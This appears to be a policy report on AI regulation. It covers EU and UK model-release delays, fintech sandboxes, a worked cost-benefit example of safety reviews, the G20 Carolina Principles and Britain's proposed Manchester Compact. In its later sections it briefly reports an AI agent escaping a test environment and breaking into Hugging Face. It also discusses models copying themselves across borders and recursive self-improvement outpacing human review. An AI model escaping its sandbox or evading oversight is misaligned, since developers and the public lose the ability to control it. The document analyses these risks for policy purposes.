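*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), compared the release of 375 language models in the US, the EU and Britain between June 2018 and May 2026. Euronews (2026) reported that companies delayed or withheld at least 11 per cent of them in the EU and 7 per cent in Britain. Regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. For example, the web app for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days late.

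*GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) attributes most of these regulatory delays to the GDPR and finds no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed any model. This is weak evidence that the Act does not delay releases, because its duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period and the European Commission could not yet enforce them.

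GovAI attributes the difference between Britain and the EU, which have broadly similar data protection laws, to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower explanations of how the law applies to language models. If that is right, regulators can prevent some delays without weakening any rule, by telling companies sooner what they have to do. This supports clause III.3, on regulatory clarity, more than it supports having fewer rules.

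A company's real reason for delaying a release in Europe is hard to know. Many European policymakers suspect that companies delay releases to make a political point, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank, while the companies say they are being prudent. A late release is also a smaller loss than an app that nobody builds, because Europeans eventually get the model.

In a 2025 survey, ACT, a trade association for app developers, reported a larger effect. Six in ten small technology companies in the EU and Britain had faced delayed access to frontier models, and nearly 60 per cent of developers had delayed their own launches. This is compatible with GovAI's much lower figure, because one late model can delay thousands of developers. But ACT represents companies that want lighter rules, and its members may blame regulation for delays that had several causes. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules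 slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* noted that a third of the European developers had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60 per cent had not.

Health care is a useful place to look for early effects of the AI Act because companies there must plan for regulation years ahead. Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, compared approvals, patents and venture capital for AI medical products before and after the EU announced the Act. Nearly all of their data, which covered six years, showed no sustained, statistically significant change. The announcement alone evidently did not drive many of these companies away. Compliance may still prove expensive, and the EU has postponed the duties likely to cost companies the most.

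### Regulatory sandboxes

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first regulatory sandbox for finance and admitted 118 firms in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019. Each firm got a case officer and tested its product on a limited number of customers for six months. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) compared firms that had already entered with firms that would enter later. Firms raised about 15 per cent more capital after entering, an increase of roughly $700,000. Comparing them with similar firms that never entered gave almost the same result. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also found that entrants were more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

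Firms probably benefited more from having a regulator examine them and explain the rules than from relief from those rules. The effect was greatest for small and young firms, which investors find hardest to judge, and entrants attracted more first-time and foreign investors. Cornelli and colleagues concluded that admission worked partly as a stamp of approval. The case officers' advice also seems to have helped, since firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less.

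A second study casts doubt on the benefit to the firms. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found that sandbox firms did better than similar outsiders but no better than they had before entering. The FCA may simply have picked good firms. But the study's fundraising comparison covered only 38 sandbox firms and 38 others, so it could easily have missed a real improvement.

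Hellmann and colleagues found stronger evidence of a benefit to other companies. After one firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry and raised more money. One explanation is that competitors can copy a solution that the regulator has accepted. The paper's example is a crowdfunding platform that agreed with the FCA to let investors certify themselves through online tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms could expect the FCA to accept the same method. The FCA might also have favoured industries that were already about to grow, in which case the sandbox did not cause all of the growth.

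Neither study shows whether customers were better off, and a firm can raise a lot of money for a product that later harms people. Cornelli and colleagues thought it was too early to judge the effects on consumers or financial stability.

There is less evidence on AI sandboxes, which EU member states have until August 2027 to set up. A company that follows its agreed sandbox plan in good faith will not be fined under the AI Act for breaches during the trial, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) explains. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies three problems: regulators' capacity, coordination between them, and whether AI providers will want to take part. The last may be the hardest to solve. Financial firms had a good reason to join the FCA's sandbox because they needed its authorisation anyway, but most AI products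 need none.

### Trust and the direction of innovation

Supporters of regulation often argue that people adopt technology faster when they trust it. The British sandbox and comparisons between countries give this some support, at least for investors. *Funding for fintechs* (2021), published by the Bank for International Settlements, reports that financial technology companies raise more equity in countries with better regulatory quality. But such countries tend to have other advantages, such as reliable courts and wealthy investors, so good regulation may not be the cause.

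Evidence about the AI Act itself is mostly opinion. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 people from companies and civil society. Some participants valued the Act as a trustworthy standard and a guide for innovation, but their opinions cannot show whether hospitals or banks will buy more AI because of it.

There is better evidence that rules can change what companies invent. French firms near the 50-employee threshold, where extra labour rules apply, shifted towards automation, which let them produce more without hiring. Legislators probably did not want this, since they had passed the rules to protect workers. After the GDPR, app developers asked for less personal data, as legislators had wanted. A government that hopes to steer AI companies towards safer products could therefore succeed or get a result it did not intend.

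### Capital, chips and talent

Europe's shortage of capital probably explains more of the American lead than any single rule whose effects economists have measured. Over the past decade, venture capital investment averaged 0.2 per cent of GDP a year in the EU and 0.7 per cent in the US, according to NBER. American funds have raised about $800 billion more than European ones since 2013, or over $60 billion a year. By comparison, the EU lost $1.6 billion a year in American investment after the GDPR.

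The capital shortage matters especially for AI because frontier models are expensive to train. The European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025) puts AI's share of global venture capital at nearly half. Funcas (2026), a Spanish research foundation, argued that the AI Act could make Europe less dependent on American technology, but only if the EU also reformed its capital markets.

However, the capital and regulation explanations overlap. Investors put less money where they expect companies to grow slowly, and strict rules may be one reason they expect this. The GDPR figure also covers only one of the laws that European start-ups have to comply with.

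Chips and talent are harder to measure, but comparing countries helps. Japan, Canada and Australia have light AI rules, and none of them has a developer to match OpenAI or Anthropic. China requires security assessments for many public chatbots, yet its companies produce some of the best open-weight models. In July 2026, for instance, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). The US and China both have large home markets, many engineers and heavy investment in computing. A country therefore needs more than light regulation to produce a leading AI industry, and can sometimes produce one under strict regulation. Chinese companies might still have done better under lighter rules, so the comparison does not rule out that regulation slows innovation.

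### A worked example of opportunity cost

Under clause III.6, regulators should take into account the benefits that people miss while a product is delayed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government is considering a three-month safety review of a new AI model that would bring benefits of $1 billion a month. The delay would cost $3 billion. The government fears an attack on payment systems that would cost $100 billion, so each percentage point by which the review cuts the chance of that attack is worth $1 billion on average. The review pays for itself if it cuts the chance by more than three percentage points.

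| Chance of the harm without a review | Chance with a review | Average harm avoided | Cost of delay | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | $6 billion | $3 billion | Gain of $3 billion |
| 5% | 2% | $3 billion | $3 billion | Break even |
| 2% | 1% | $1 billion | $3 billion | Loss of $2 billion |
| 1% | 0% | $1 billion | $3 billion | Loss of $2 billion |

The last row shows that even a perfect review is not worthwhile if the danger is small enough to begin with. A perfect review would gain $2 billion if the danger were 5 per cent, but lose $1 billion if it were 2 per cent.

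Nobody can reliably tell whether a new kind of model has a 2 per cent or a 5 per cent risk of causing a disaster. Even if developers had already released 20 similar models without a disaster, that record would be only weak evidence for the lower figure. The chance of such a record would be about 67 per cent if each release carried a 2 per cent risk, and 36 per cent if each carried a 5 per cent risk. The next model may also have abilities that the first 20 lacked. Tests can show whether a model can break into a bank's network, but not how likely someone is to use it that way.

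The cost of delay is also less certain than it looks. If people can keep using an older model with 80 per cent of the benefit, the review costs only $600 million and has to cut the chance of harm by 0.6 percentage points to be worthwhile.

If a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model during the review, attackers and ordinary users can both switch to it. The review then prevents less harm, but users also lose less by waiting. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* makes the general point that a rival's release can shorten the advantage of holding a model back. Rivals can release weights quickly, as Moonshot did when it published Kimi K3's only 11 days after announcing the model.

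Regulators can count the days of a delay and estimate the lost sales, but they can only guess at the chance of a disaster. They may therefore give the losses from delay too much weight because they are easier to estimate. They may also give too much weight to preventing a disaster, since officials usually get more blame for a disaster they allowed than for benefits that nobody noticed were missing.

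A government can make the decision easier by shortening the review. In the original example, a one-month review would cost $1 billion, so it would have to cut the chance of harm by only one percentage point to justify that cost. If the most useful tests fit into that month, the other two months are probably not worth the delay.

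## From the ministers' meeting to the Miami summit

In the three months after the ministers met in Chapel Hill, business groups praised the Carolina Principles, no government appears to have acted on them, and Britain, which will hold the next G20 presidency, began asking for something quite different. As of 5 December, the leaders' summit in Miami had not yet taken place.

### Reactions to the agreement

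American business groups quickly welcomed the outcome. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Welcomes G20 Ministerial Focus on Innovation and Prosperity* (2026), Neil Bradley, chief policy officer of the Chamber, the country's largest business lobby, thanked Howard Lutnick and Michael Kratsios for building a consensus. He wanted "sensible regulatory frameworks" and cooperation between companies and governments, and did not object to new regulators.

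The Chamber has an interest in the outcome because its members would bear much of the cost of new rules. It also hosts the B20, a business forum and the only outside group the US appears to have recognised this year. The Chamber planned to bring more than 2,000 people from over 60 countries to Washington for the B20 summit in November. Trade unions had no comparable official way to comment on the G20's work.

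In a letter to Lutnick and Kratsios on 8 September, the Council for Innovation Promotion (C4IP, 2026), which campaigns for stronger intellectual property rights, welcomed the idea that policymakers should consider the harm from delay as well as the risks of a technology. Its summary of clause III.6 is more balanced than the clause, which explicitly mentions only the harm from waiting.

C4IP also praised the ministerial statement for recognising the role of copyright, although Lutnick had told the same ministers that AI companies should be free to train on copyrighted works. In its letter, C4IP calls new technology and intellectual property rights "mutually reinforcing". They often are, since a patent can help an inventor raise money, but a stronger right for a novelist is an extra cost for an AI company that wants to train a model on the novel. Lutnick and C4IP could both like the statement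 because ministers had left that conflict to national law. The praise also served to introduce C4IP's closing request for "legislative reforms" in the US.

No large AI safety or civil-society organisation appears to have published a detailed response. A non-binding text that never mentions AI is a poor target for a campaign, and that summer's incidents gave these groups more urgent work.

The Fudan University researcher who accused the US of serving its own companies also tried to explain why the US chose the G20. Unlike the G7, the G20 includes China, India and Brazil. The Global Times article argues that Washington could use the G20 to see how different countries respond to light regulation, and apply the lessons to later deals on AI exports and standards. This is plausible, though any government that wanted wide support would have chosen the same forum. The article also repeats the common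 mistake of saying that the principles generally avoid new AI regulators.

The researcher proposed asking who controls the infrastructure and the standards, instead of arguing about whether regulation should be light or heavy. A country can use a foreign chatbot without having the computers, engineers or companies to build one. This is a fair criticism of the principles, which offer more to a country with inventors to support than to one that buys everything from abroad. However, Part I includes research funding and better laboratories, which are how a country would start to build its own capacity.

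In *Finale in Miami*, a paper for the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, Brozus (2026) criticizes the whole US G20 presidency as "disruptive".

### Whether any government has used the principles

No government, regulator or legislature appears to have cited the Carolina Principles as a reason to adopt, delay or drop a rule. A ministry that began drafting a bill in September would probably still be working on it three months later. The first citations are likely to come in settings where quoting a text creates no obligation, such as a parliamentary hearing on Brazil's AI bill or a trade negotiation.

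Britain accepted the principles in September and was putting off an AI law by December. The principles did not cause the delay, though they could easily be credited with it. The government has decided to seek international agreement on AI safeguards before it introduces its own law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It says it wants common safeguards through the G20 first, so it is holding back in the hope of an international rule, which is not what Washington wanted.

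### American politics after the meeting

The Fudan researcher also linked the principles to the US midterm elections in November. AI companies and technology billionaires were spending more on the campaigns, while residents in several states opposed data centres because of their power and water use. In the researcher's view, the administration promoted light regulation abroad partly to reassure investors that its policy would last. The timing does not fit this explanation very well, because the US had made technology and deregulation priorities of its G20 presidency in December 2025. Also, few voters or investors pay much attention to a G20 working group.

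Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. This does not directly change the American position in the G20, which the president's officials decide. But it makes a federal law on frontier models more likely, although Trump could veto one. Such a law would be "new regulation" under clause III.2, so the US, like other countries, would have to explain which gap in existing law it filled. The US could easily point to a gap, since in June the Commerce Department had to stretch an export law to restrict Anthropic's models.

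Relations with China could affect AI policy more than anything in the G20 text. Trump visited Beijing in May, and the two presidents had several more chances to meet before the end of the year, including at an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November. In *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, Patrick (2026) reports that delegates told the South China Morning Post the US was treating Miami mainly as a setting for another Trump–Xi meeting, with one delegate calling the gathering "a pretty backdrop for a photo of Trump and Xi".

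American and Chinese companies build nearly all the leading models, so a bilateral agreement could achieve things that the Carolina Principles cannot. For example, each government could agree to warn the other within hours if an AI agent escaped from a test and entered computers in the other's country. This would require only the two governments' consent and a direct phone line between them. But other countries, such as Indonesia and Brazil, would have no say in the agreement, even if the agent had also broken into their computers.

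### The summit of 14 and 15 December

Leaders are due to meet at Trump National Doral, the president's golf resort near Miami. They are to consider adopting the principles, but it is not certain they will, because the principles are only a small part of what their declaration must cover.

Negotiations on the declaration have gone on all year. At the second sherpa meeting, at the end of June, the US tried to remove language on poverty reduction, the energy transition and gender, two delegates told Patrick. They said it wanted to concentrate on immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade". AI was not on that list, which suggests it was not the Americans' main concern in the negotiations. The omission may mean little, though, because ministers had not yet adopted the principles and new technology was still one of the presidency's three official priorities.

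By early December the draft was at an advanced stage, according to Marat Berdyev, the Russian ambassador responsible for the G20. In RIA Novosti's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия* (2026), he said that members still disagreed about some sections, but trade was the only one he named. Izvestia, which interviewed him, reported that the US wanted the declaration to legitimise certain trade restrictions. This is one delegation's account, and Russia has its own reasons to blame Washington, but a trade dispute is plausible after a year of American tariffs.

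If there is a declaration, it will probably support the principles in some form. Ministers from the same governments have already agreed to them, and any leader who objected now would have to explain what had changed since September. The support will be strongest if leaders "endorse" the principles, weaker if they "welcome" them and weakest if they only "take note of" them.

However, leaders have to agree on the whole declaration, so a dispute about tariffs could block a paragraph on AI that nobody opposes. If that happened, the US could mention the principles in a chair's statement or ask leaders to adopt a separate text on technology. The second option has a recent precedent, as the G20 Research Group lists separate texts by trade ministers on forced labour and on the use of food trade as a weapon. Even if the US did neither, the ministers' adoption of the principles would stand.

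Not every leader will attend the Miami summit. Foreign minister Sergei Lavrov will lead the Russian delegation, according to Volkov's *Саммит G20 во Флориде 14-15 декабря 2026* (2026). PoliticsHome reported that Andy Burnham, who became Britain's prime minister in July, planned to attend. It also quoted an expert who expected a "slimmed-down" and "unusual" meeting. South Africa remains excluded.

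Leaders have also set out their priorities in *G20 USA* (2026), a volume of short articles that Global Governance Media published before the summit. Most chose titles about growth, security or cooperation, and Trump's is "Our future is very, very bright". Two of the titles would not fit easily into a programme of lighter regulation. Xi Jinping called his article "We need just, equitable artificial intelligence governance", and Burnham, in his title, promises to deal with AI, climate and the agenda for 2027.

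Xi probably uses "just" and "equitable" to refer more to poorer countries' access to AI than to limits on what companies can build. Fortune (2026) reported that at a conference in July he offered developing countries 5,000 AI training opportunities over five years and promised 30 countries access to a Chinese weather-warning system. He said closer partnerships could help prevent "historical injustice in AI". These offers are compatible with the Carolina Principles, which encourage training and voluntary cooperation. They also help China compete for influence. One analyst told Fortune that China's new AI cooperation organisation could be seen as its answer to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains.

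### Britain's plans for 2027

Before AI became the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency, the previous prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised a summit about growth, fair trade and investment. He made the promise in November 2025, when he confirmed that Britain would host the G20 in 2027, according to the UK government's *Growth and opportunity set to be at the heart of UK-hosted G20*.

Burnham changed this less than three weeks after his own government had accepted the Carolina Principles. In a speech to the UN General Assembly, he promised to put AI at the centre of the presidency and work towards shared global principles and standards, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). He wanted these to give governments the transparency and access they needed to prepare for dangers. He also argued that governments, not technology companies, must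 take the biggest decisions about AI, according to Koopman's *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (2026).

Britain hopes to act as an honest broker between the US and China, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its main asset is the AI Security Institute, which has more technical expertise than most governments have. Burnham admitted that it would be hard to design controls both countries would accept, according to *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (Sputnik, 2026). G20 leaders are to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027.

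In October, ministers were still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). The plan became more definite on 30 November, when Burnham appeared before a committee of senior MPs with a letter he had received from the institute the day before.

The letter warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up development. If a model writes much of the code and runs many of the experiments for its successor, the successor may do the same work better and faster. After a few rounds, engineers might be approving changes they no longer had time to understand. If AI can continue this process without people, it is called recursive self-improvement. The institute did not predict that this would happen. "How far this goes is highly uncertain,"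 Burnham read from the letter, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

According to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026), Burnham went further, telling the MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and could come to cause significant harm. A recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people, had made the danger seem closer. Burnham thought AI tools may have played a role in the attack, but investigators had not yet confirmed this.

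In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), UK Prime Minister Burnham called on governments to agree urgently that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He proposed an agreement called the Manchester Compact. According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), it would have four guardrails: people should be able to intervene when AI goes wrong, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should check that models are safe, and safeguards should be in place against misuse. No other government has agreed to it yet. The AI Security Institute is due to publish standards for discussion before the Miami summit.

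The break-in at Hugging Face shows what the guardrails might do. The first would have required OpenAI to have a reliable way to notice that its agent had left the test and to stop it. The second would have required it to report the incident to governments promptly. An independent check of the test environment might have found the way out before the agent did. The fourth guardrail would not have helped much, because nobody was trying to misuse the model. The Carolina Principles do not include any steps for developers to take.

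A government can support the Compact without abandoning the Carolina Principles. An AI system that helps design its own successor is surely novel enough to justify a new rule under clause III.2, and none of the four guardrails requires a new regulator. In some ways the Compact returns to the G20 AI Principles of 2019, which also set expectations for developers.

The larger obstacle is American policy. Kratsios has repeatedly rejected global governance of AI, and he may well see a British compact as an attempt to bring it back. Still, the US, the EU and China all have some checks on AI models already, so Britain could ask each of them to accept an international version of its own checks. The most likely result is a non-binding text that leaves the checks to each country, perhaps again with the qualifier "where appropriate".

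This would be a serious weakness for some of the guardrails. If France checks medical chatbots badly, mostly French patients suffer. But if a developer loses control of a model that can copy itself onto computers in other countries, good rules in those countries will not prevent the harm, so the developer's own country has to act. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) therefore says that Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs the US and China to take part.

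Another possibility is what a Politico report, cited in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), calls a coalition of the willing. It would not need every G20 member's consent, so it could agree sooner and on stricter wording. But its rules would apply directly to few of the leading developers. Suppose 15 governments joined, without the US or China, and required every frontier developer based in their countries to report incidents. If nine of the ten leading developers were in the US and China, the rule would cover only one. The coalition could cover the other nine only by making incident reports a condition of selling to its citizens, and some companies might then release their models there late or not at all.

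This is also the best argument for Britain's decision to put an international agreement before its own law. A rule that applied only in Britain might delay new models there without changing how American companies build them. But the Manchester summit is almost a year away, models are improving quickly, and an agreement may never come. A British law on incident reporting could also give other countries something to copy. MPs have been pressing for stronger oversight at home, and Barker thought Burnham's timetable might change considerably.

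Britain is meanwhile strengthening its defences against cyberattacks. A bill before Parliament would require operators of essential services, data centres and IT companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and the latest budget included £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to EconoTimes. The bill mainly concerns the victims of attacks. If an AI agent broke into a British hospital network, the hospital would have to report it, but the developer would not necessarily have to disclose that the agent was its own.

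### How far G20 members keep their promises

Each government will be responsible for carrying out whatever leaders agree in Miami or Manchester. The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto picks some of the main promises from each leaders' summit and checks what every member did about them before the next one. A member gets +1 for keeping a promise fully or almost fully, 0 for partial progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite. The group then averages the scores and converts them to percentages, with −1 equal to 0 per cent, 0 to 50 per cent and +1 to 100 per cent.

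These percentages are easy to misread. Suppose that, of 20 members, ten keep a promise fully, six make some progress and four do nothing. The average is +0.3, which converts to 65 per cent, although only half of the members fully kept the promise. If all 20 had made only some progress, the score would still be 50 per cent.

Over the years, the group's overall average score for keeping its promises has been roughly 70 per cent. This may be consistent with the South African review's finding in 2025 that members did not keep enough of their promises, since members would reach 70 per cent by keeping four promises in ten and making partial progress on the other six. AI and other digital subjects make up a small share of the promises scored, so a single easy or difficult promise can noticeably change the average for that field.

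The Carolina Principles will probably be scored under this system only if leaders endorse them and the researchers choose one of the aims. The scores would then depend heavily on which aim they chose. If they chose basic research, nearly every member would get +1 without spending anything extra, because it already funds such research. If they chose clause III.2, a country that passed no AI law would seem to have complied, even if it had never planned one. A country that did pass a law could claim to have filled a gap, and the researchers would have to judge whether the gap was real.

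A high score would not show that the principles had caused anything, because governments tend to promise what they already intend to do, especially when any member can block the text. Suppose that six G20 members drop AI bills in 2027. To know how many did so because of the principles, a researcher would have to estimate how many would have dropped them anyway, for example by looking at a similar number of countries outside the G20 with similar bills. If five of those countries also dropped theirs, the principles could probably account for only about one of the six. The comparison would be imperfect, because the principles may influence governments outside the G20 too. South Africa, a member that took no part in the agreement, could also serve as a comparison, but a single country is far too few to be reliable.

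Documents would be better evidence than scores. If a finance ministry's advice against an AI bill quoted clause III.2, and the cabinet dropped the bill a week later, that would be good reason to think the principles had influenced the decision. But such advice is usually confidential, and people outside the government may not be able to read it for years.
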